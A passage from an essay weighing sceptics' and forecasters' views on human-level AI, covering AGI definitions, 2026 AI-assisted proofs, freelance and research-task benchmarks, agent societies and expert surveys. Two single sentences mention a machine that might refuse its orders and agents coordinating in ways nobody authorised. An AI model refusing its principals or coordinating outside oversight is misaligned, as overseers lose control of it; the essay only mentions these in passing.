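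He returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Pinker remarks that 2027, which the forecasters had considered the most likely year, was only six weeks away. He acknowledges that their median dates were later. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other single year and still expect a later date.

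Pinker's concessions show that the claim that intelligence consists of mechanisms helps little with prediction. They don't refute it, since it is a claim about what intelligence is. To forecast from it, Pinker would have to know which problems the mechanisms inside a large network can't solve, and when he guessed, he underestimated what such networks could do. Alexander's cruder assumption, that the next model will be better than the last, did well over the same years.

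### Who decides what counts

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) give a different reason for doubting that human-level intelligence is a single point on a scale. They argue that anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are valuable, and that AI researchers often present this decision as a technical one.

Philosophers call words like "cruel" or "healthy" *thick concepts* because they both describe something and judge it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say "intelligence" is another. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly calling it good, and people with different values will disagree about that even if they agree on all the facts about a machine.

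They sort definitions of AGI by the choices behind them. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do for their families and neighbours. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an ordinary house and make coffee. The "levels of AGI" proposal leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to measure than other tasks.

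Some of the choices are less obvious. Most tests examine one model working alone, as though intelligence belonged to individuals rather than groups, an assumption Collins also objects to. And most definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that a definition could also include the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. This choice affects what companies build, because a machine built to that definition might refuse its orders.

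They are right that such choices are unavoidable, and their example from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig illustrates this. In 2023 these two AI researchers wrote that models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, while admitting that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. The measurements don't show that arithmetic is one of the less important parts.

Forecasting is still possible. Someone has to decide whether the definition of "AGI" includes making coffee, but whether a machine can make coffee in 2028 is a matter of fact. The argument counts against forecasts that leave "AGI" undefined, and against people who switch definitions when a test turns out to be too hard or too easy, but it is no reason to expect any particular ability to arrive late.

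In the interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), the philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale. He argues mainly from what it takes to have a mind, which he holds requires being an organism with a point of view. Present-day models would not qualify, however well they did on tests.

### Already there, or just over halfway

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests). Their argument is mostly about what the standard should be. They say general intelligence doesn't require perfection or competence at everything, since no person has either, and it doesn't require thinking the way people do. We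 credit other people with general intelligence because of what they can do across many subjects, and the researchers conclude that current language models have it by the same evidence.

This is a useful correction to sceptics who ask more of machines than of people, the fallacy Papert complained about. But Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion partly by choosing a low threshold. A person can be generally intelligent and still be unable to do most jobs, so their conclusion doesn't imply that machines can do the full range of intellectual tasks about as well as people.

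Marcus disagrees with them, since by his own definition even GPT-6 Astra, released seven months later, falls far short of AGI. Hong's results also count against the claim if it is taken to cover ordinary office work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument applies too, because the *Nature* article's conclusion depends on deciding which failures don't matter.

Four months earlier, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty colleagues, including Marcus, had tried to replace such judgements with a score. In *A Definition of AGI*, they defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They reduced the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities, to ten categories, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and storing long-term memories. Each category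 is worth 10%, and a machine that matched the adult on all ten would score 100%.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The scores for separate abilities are more informative than these totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't learn something in one conversation and keep it for the next. Developers work around this by giving models notes or very long inputs, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as covering up the weakness.

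Chen and colleagues' verdict and this score came out within four months of each other and concern much the same generation of models. The disagreement is about which standard to apply. The *Nature* article seems right that a man who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury still has general intelligence in the ordinary sense. But he couldn't train for a new profession, and an employer would care more about that than about the 90% he might still score.

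The equal weights are also a choice, and a total of 57% doesn't mean that the work is 57% done. The score rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and at that rate two more full versions would take it past 100%. But the missing points include all ten for long-term memory, where both models scored zero, so there is no trend to extend in that category. A system that learned on the job might gain most of those ten points in a single year, or the category might stay near zero while the others approached their maximum. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies how people use AI, seems to have this kind of uneven profile in mind when he calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

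## Whether expert work and discovery require membership in a human community

Several of the sceptics' arguments imply that a machine that has read everything a community of experts wrote, but has never belonged to that community, should be able to repeat what the experts know but not do their work or add to their knowledge. Collins bases this prediction on tacit knowledge, and Gopnik and her colleagues base it on their view that language models are a cultural technology. By December 2026 there was evidence from mathematics, freelance work and AI research, and the evidence from mathematics fits the prediction least well.

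### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, after OpenAI ran thousands of agents in parallel for 88 hours.

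In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI's model solved 63% of these completely and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

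The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all lie on one line. If they do, mathematicians know much more precisely how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from the standard estimate. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with Claude.

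On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains two ways in which spaces can be the same. They are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches up their points. They are smoothly the same if there is such a map and both it and its inverse have derivatives everywhere. The function *y* = *x*³, for example, is continuous and has a continuous inverse, but the inverse has no finite derivative at zero. Because another map might work where one fails, showing that two spaces differ smoothly requires ruling out every possible map.

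Mathematicians tell spaces apart with an *invariant*, a quantity that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same. OpenAI's model constructed spaces that are topologically four-dimensional spheres and showed that Khovanov homology, an invariant from the 1990s, distinguishes them from the standard sphere.

### How far people guided the machines

Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the search toward certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. For example, the proof uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested the chain's length. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted having only a limited grasp of some of the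 mathematics. So a member of the community set the direction, but the proof went beyond what he knew.

The October results covered too many problems for anyone to have steered them so closely. But as Leech and colleagues point out, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the problems, so outsiders can't tell how many hints the other prompts contained.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If the draft is correct, people were closer to a proof than anyone realised, but the machine's proof would be no less a discovery.

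A sceptic can still ask whether the machines had new ideas or only combined old ones, and the answer seems to differ from proof to proof. In October OpenAI's model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance he thought the proof of the full hypothesis worked quite differently. Ciprian Manolescu, a topologist at Stanford, said that the December proof contained new ideas and also built partly on his own work, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). Mathematicians would say much the same about most good papers in their field. Even the quasi-Riemann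 proof counts against the prediction, because nobody in the community had managed to combine those ideas.

### Why proof is a special case

Membership in a human community may matter least in mathematics, because a program can check a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments, and a small part of it called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean as hyper-literal and as an older style of computing than a language model. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Volunteers certified it in a day by running several independent checkers, written in different programming languages so that a bug in one was unlikely to appear in another.

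The physicists Collins studied judged a paper partly by its author and journal, but a mathematician can check a Lean proof without knowing where it came from. A proof checker can also supply the score for reinforcement learning, so a model can improve without learning what mathematicians find convincing.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives a correct statement as the first of its four criteria. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original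 problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. In December, Lean checked that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but specialists have to read the papers to check the further result that there are infinitely many.

The machines therefore still depend on mathematicians for definitions, trusted statements and a list of problems worth solving. Collins could fairly call that dependence on a community, but mathematicians can write all of these things down, and a model can read them.

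### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them, Terence Tao, published on his blog (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but object to what companies are doing with that ability. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution for years, until it could go into a textbook. Without people willing to do this work, the medallists say, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive".

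This is mainly a claim about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't support the view that machines couldn't discover things. But it points to work the machines had left undone. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who signed the declaration, said in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof.

OpenAI has begun asking outsiders to explain its results and make sure they credit earlier researchers. A few weeks after the October release, it disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems can't be solved much faster than by brute force. The result doesn't make NP-hard problems tractable. OpenAI gave the work of explanation and credit to a group that included the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries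 in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

Machines may become able to explain proofs too. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways. Doğan also finds it strange that a profession that hired and promoted people for their output now blames machines for producing so much. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

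Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, says in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and that the declaration treats only the second attitude as right. He leads a group at Cambridge that tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by first working out how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, and Gowers admits that one of the main reasons for the project has gone. This bears directly on the sceptics' argument, because it is an unusually clear case of a machine doing what experts do without copying how they do it.

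### Freelance projects

Most paid work has no automatic checker like Lean. *Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. The median project had taken the professional more than eleven hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. People then compare the result with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

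In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rise of nearly 39 points in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the membership argument. No architect or animator took the models on as apprentices, and human judges assessed the work with a client's standards in mind. A sceptic who expected machines to stop improving at tasks a program couldn't score would not have predicted this rise.

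However, the index leaves out much of what Collins cares about. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that depends on talking to the client or belonging to a team. An agent receives a project only after the client has put what they want into words. Good freelancers often notice that the brief describes the wrong thing, or know which question to ask before starting, but the index does not measure these skills.

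Failures on the index also don't necessarily show a lack of socialisation. In 2025 the usual faults were poor quality, unfinished work and damaged files. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, which people who have never worked in film can see is wrong. Testing the membership argument would require sorting the remaining failures into those that any careful outsider could spot and those that only people in the trade would notice. If membership is the obstacle, the second group should make up a growing share as models improve.

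### Research tasks

OpenAI's figures on its own laboratory come closer to testing work inside a community, because the tasks are whatever its researchers hand over during the day. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish such tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

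That low figure is interesting because serving code is software, and tests can usually show whether software works. Being easy to check doesn't seem to be enough. Collins might say that the code has to fit into a large system with quirks that only the engineers who built it know, but the code may also just be difficult.

A newly hired engineer also lacks unwritten local knowledge, but picks it up in a few months by working alongside the others. The agents mostly start each task afresh. If missing local knowledge holds them back, they should improve sharply on serving code once they can keep what they learned from earlier tasks and read the team's discussions. If the code itself is hard, neither change should help much. OpenAI's published rates don't show which explanation is right. The rise since March is also a little hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. They may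 have learned which tasks suit the agents, or started handing over harder ones.

### Groups of agents

A machine that can't join a human community might form one with other machines. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, using groups of 24 or more language-model agents. In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, but the groups still settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference for them, and a small number of agents that stuck to an alternative could get a whole group to switch.

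The groups had formed a convention without anyone imposing it. But any name would have worked equally well, so later agents had nothing to improve.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to cumulative culture. A coding agent rewrote parts of its own program, and the system tested each new version on programming tasks. Versions that worked went into an archive, and any of them could become the starting point for later ones. After 80 rounds, the success rate on a set of real software problems had risen from 20% to 50%. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each version could build only on the latest, the agents improved less. The archive preserved several lines of work long enough for them to produce improvements, which may also be why Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups did best. Today's models start far above 50%, but the experiment is relevant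 here because its improvements accumulated.

A program supplied the score in that experiment. Agents did much worse as a society on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that they hardly adapted to the agents they talked to, and that no lasting leaders or shared views emerged despite the huge number of posts. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a shared memory.

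Collins would probably see Moltbook as support for his view that talk alone doesn't produce a society among participants who were never socialised. If the researchers are right about memory, though, engineers can work on the obstacle. In other settings, agents have coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. The evidence so far is that agents can accumulate know-how when they get feedback from outside the group on which changes are improvements. Human communities often have to work that out among themselves, and no experiment has yet shown agents doing it well.

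### Capability and its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on how quickly human institutions change rather than on whether machines can join them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adoption, when organisations learn to use those products. Adoption is usually slow. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required.

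They restated this view with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

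This is compatible with almost any date for human-level AI. A machine could match people at every intellectual task in 2028, and hospitals could still need twenty years to reorganise around it. It is therefore a mistake to expect the economy to change as fast as the models do, or to conclude from an office that has barely changed that the models have stopped improving.

The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI similarly raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. If so, human-level AI is further away than AI's results in mathematics suggest, because so much work has no verifiable answer.

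The Remote Labor Index counts against the strongest form of this claim, since people judged those projects and success still rose quickly. It doesn't refute the claim, because the gap can grow while performance improves on both kinds of task. The gap is hard to measure because nobody has a scale for comparing a proof in number theory with a product animation. OpenAI could provide better evidence by dividing its research tasks of equal length into those a program can score and those it can't, then publishing both success rates over time to show whether the gap between them is growing.

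Forecasters answer the argument about adoption by saying that AI can speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an agent can operate software made for people, write the code that connects it to an old database, and train the staff. The reply is even more persuasive when the question is how fast AI improves AI, because only the laboratories need to adapt, and nobody has a stronger incentive to do so or more practice.

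Even in mathematics, some parts of adoption have moved much faster than others. Volunteers needed one day to certify a proof that no referee could have read. Making it understandable to people will take much longer, though models may be able to help. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Techno-Science reports that the institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider an award. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules come from "a pre-AI era", and he had not yet decided what to do about them.

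AI can shorten delays that consist of work, but a better model cannot shorten a two-year waiting period, which only the people in charge can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing in fields such as medicine, where many delays are deliberate and exist to protect people.

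## How the predictions of both sides have been judged

Most of the sceptics' arguments give no date, so it is hard to judge whether they were right. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed a way to assess them. They count any statement about future AI as a prediction if events could show it to be false. Where a philosophical argument contains no such statement, they look for one in the intuitions behind it. They try not to exaggerate arguments they dislike or understate ones they favour.

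Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem yields only a modest prediction, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. Other arguments yield almost no predictions. For example, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner outperforms all others in every possible circumstance, but this still allows for a program that outperforms people in every situation a person will ever meet.

Searle's Chinese room assumes a machine that performs perfectly, yet Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from his paper. The first was that philosophical progress on how understanding symbols differs from handling them might help people design better AI. The second was that symbolic AI would fail, because its builders credited simple programs with understanding. The third was that a team building from brain-like components would beat an otherwise equal team writing ordinary programs. In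 2014 they counted the first two as correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI, and thought it was too early to judge the third.

That verdict seems generous. Symbolic AI did fail to reach its goal, but no philosophical explanation of understanding led engineers to replace it. The prediction about components now looks wrong, since the systems that have passed short Turing tests run on ordinary digital chips. Neural networks borrow an idea from the brain, but to Searle a network running on a computer was still just a program.

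Armstrong and colleagues also used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. The experts' dates were so far apart that most of them had to be wrong. The similar spread doesn't prove that the experts knew no more than anyone else, because two groups can be equally scattered around different dates. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

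Research on expertise gives a reason to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be unreliable. Experts judge well when they do the same kind of task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI may do it only a few times in a career and may not live to see the outcome.

### Why Dreyfus did better than the founders

Armstrong and colleagues use the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, as their example of a prediction that deserved trust but failed. John McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, wanted ten people to spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. The four broke the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search would be too slow. Armstrong and colleagues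 say that the proposal should by any reasonable measure have been more reliable than Dreyfus's paper, but turned out to be less reliable.

The Dartmouth proposal did better than that if it is read literally. It promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, and Newell and Simon brought a program to the workshop that proved theorems in logic. The implied claim that the rest would be fairly easy turned out to be wrong. The verdict therefore depends on which claim the reader takes from the text, which is a weakness of this method.

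Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient", although he had no training in computing and contradicted nearly everyone who had. He expected the optimism of the time to fade, and he saw that ambiguous language would be a serious obstacle. They fault him for going too far when he wrote that computers might be near their limit and that progress would eventually need machines that weren't digital.

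One reason Dreyfus did better is that the founders of AI had years of feedback about computers but hardly any about how much people do when they understand a sentence. They used language easily and assumed it would be easy to describe. Dreyfus came from a branch of philosophy that studied the things people do without noticing. The founders also had little sense of how much computing intelligence might require. Rochester's computer had about nine kilobytes of memory, so expecting intelligence from it meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

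Dreyfus also expected new AI projects to stall because earlier ones had. Forecasters call this taking the *outside view*, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out.

A less flattering explanation is that "not soon" is an easy prediction to get right. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030, and a sceptic has said every year since 1956 that it is more than ten years away. The sceptic will have been right 64 times out of 74, or 86% of the time, but wrong every year from 2020 on, when the answer mattered most. Dreyfus deserves more credit than this sceptic because he explained where rule-based programs would get stuck and why. But his record looked better in 2014 than it does now that digital computers can use language.

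### Forecasts that have come due

Along with their ten-year forecast for chess, Simon and Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within the same period. The chess forecast took 40 years to come true. The theorem took 39 years if one counts the Robbins problem, an old question in algebra that a program settled in 1996, and nearly 70 if only famous problems count. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years judges would often mistake a machine for a person after five minutes of questioning. Machines had clearly done this by 2025, so his prediction came true at most 25 years late.

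In each case the forecasters correctly predicted what machines would do but expected it too soon. If today's forecasts are off by the same factor as Simon's was for chess, Hassabis's two to three years will turn out to be eight to twelve. That delay would matter for business planning, but it would still be much sooner than most sceptics expected.

Kurzweil's record is more mixed. Armstrong and colleagues divided his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers work through them in random order, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. They find 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. But the reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him higher scores, 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. When Armstrong repeated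 the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that Kurzweil's trend in computing power deserved more trust than his judgement. They tested a trend by asking whether it would have held if history had gone a little differently. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which covers everything from the evolution of life to computers, failed this test because a meteor or a worse Black Death could have greatly changed its dates. The growth of computing power did better because it had continued through several changes of technology.

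Some more recent forecasts have slipped too. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, gave a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he later said seven years were left, with the caveat that the ten years had applied only "if we really tried". Because of that caveat, missing the date would not show that the forecast was wrong. In a collection of forecasts published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Goertzel said that human-level AI would arrive on 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and joked that he would delay it until then for the sake of the party. Another researcher in the collection answered "between 20 and 2,000 years".

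Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years, and in March 2024 that it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. But in October 2025 AI agents still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Misses like these are a good reason to discount the next date the same person gives. They are much weaker evidence of how far away human-level AI is, because they rule out only the earliest dates.

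### Marcus's bets and Hofstadter's change of mind

Few sceptics have said what would prove them wrong, but Gary Marcus has done so repeatedly. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would not manage three of five tasks. The tasks were to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check. Musk didn't respond.

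In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet with Marcus on a longer list of ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so his side of the bet makes financial sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. Three of the tasks require work good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, and Brundage needs at least one of these even if AI does the other seven. He could argue that the proofs of 2026 include a discovery of that quality, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts.

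The tasks on the list are so hard that a win for Marcus would be weak evidence of whether AI had reached human level. Very few people can write an Oscar-quality screenplay, and a machine that couldn't might still do most office work. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is a better test of the sceptics' position because it depends on long interviews that ordinary people can pass.

Douglas Hofstadter eventually gave up his scepticism, though he had made no bet. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue's 1997 victory proved him wrong, but he was still a sceptic in 2022, when he published nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered seriously, such as one about the record for walking across the English Channel.

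In a 2023 interview, after GPT-4 came out, Hofstadter said that he had thought machines were a very long way from rivalling human intelligence and that this belief was collapsing. He described how machines had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and answering hard questions. He still disliked the results, and that summer he criticised an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

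Hofstadter's reversal matters more than most because he had long held a theory that thinking depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Pinker conceded less. He admitted underestimating language models but kept his view of intelligence.

### Who answered the surveys, and what they were asked

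*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Its question on embodiment, which Baum later used in his reply to Collins, offered a choice between a physical body, a virtual one and hardly any (AI Impacts, *AGI-09 Survey*). Only a few respondents strongly favoured robotics (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). The majority who did not have been right about conversation and mathematics.

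Their predictions about the effect of funding were less accurate. Most doubted that even $100 billion a year would help much, because they expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Language models have since improved largely because companies spent enormous sums on computing.

People who attend a conference on AGI are probably optimistic about it. Goertzel and colleagues mention a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI. In that poll, 41% said computers would need more than 50 years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. The 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists also suggests that the famous forecasts were unrepresentative. The largest group in that survey expected a wait of more than 50 years, and they were right.

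The survey that comes closest to comparing the two sides took place in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe polling four groups, including 43 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 72 participants in conferences on AGI. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the philosophers and theorists gave a 50% chance of this by 2048, and the AGI researchers gave the same chance by 2040.

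The eight-year gap is surprisingly small, and the groups differed more about what would follow human-level AI. The median AGI researcher saw a 90% chance that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of it, while the median philosopher or theorist saw a 60% chance. The official results from PT-AI, the philosophers' conference, show that 28 of the 170 respondents across all four groups answered "never" when asked by what year they would be 90% confident that human-level AI would exist. The averages exclude those answers, so they don't reflect some of the strongest scepticism.

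For its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), asked about methods for reaching AGI rather than when it would arrive. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 responses came from academics and 19% from people in companies. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that over 60% thought any system approaching human reasoning would need symbolic methods.

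Sceptics often cite the 76%, but it isn't a forecast, because someone could expect a new approach by 2028 and still answer "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as scaling up. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning and tools, and respondents might disagree about whether that is the 2025 approach scaled up or a different one.

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has questioned researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its latest survey, presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the responses date from December 2024, before the rapid progress of the past two years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied.

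The main survey question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which respondents to each survey thought there was a 50% chance of this.

| Asked in | Respondents | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | every task | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | every task | 2047 |
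| 2024 | 1,580 | every task | 2042 |
| 2024 | 1,580 (total) | every occupation | 2098 |

AI Impacts can't fully explain the last row. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation too. Yet when AI Impacts asked about occupations, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. Changing the question made about three times as much difference as eight years of progress in AI. Quoting 2042 without 2098 leaves out half of the result.

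The predicted date moved earlier in every survey, which suggests that researchers were slow to react to progress. If they had taken in all the evidence they had, they shouldn't have been able to predict which way they would next change their minds. But 12 years of the 19-year shift came in one step between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, so it could also have been a single large surprise.

Company hype is unlikely to explain these dates. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that most of the 1,580 were academics without company ties. The leading laboratories are probably under-represented because they publish less than they used to. Portfolio also cites a separate panel of experts whose median member expects much less progress than the heads of those laboratories do.

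A small poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when they expected AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible. The sample is too small to carry much weight, and the definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts'.

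None of these surveys targeted psychologists, linguists or sociologists. AI Impacts finds its respondents through machine learning publications, which leaves out sociologists such as Collins. Müller and Bostrom came closest by surveying a conference on philosophy and theory, but its participants were already interested in AI. So nobody knows how typical Hofstadter's change of mind is, or whether most cognitive scientists ever shared the sceptics' views.

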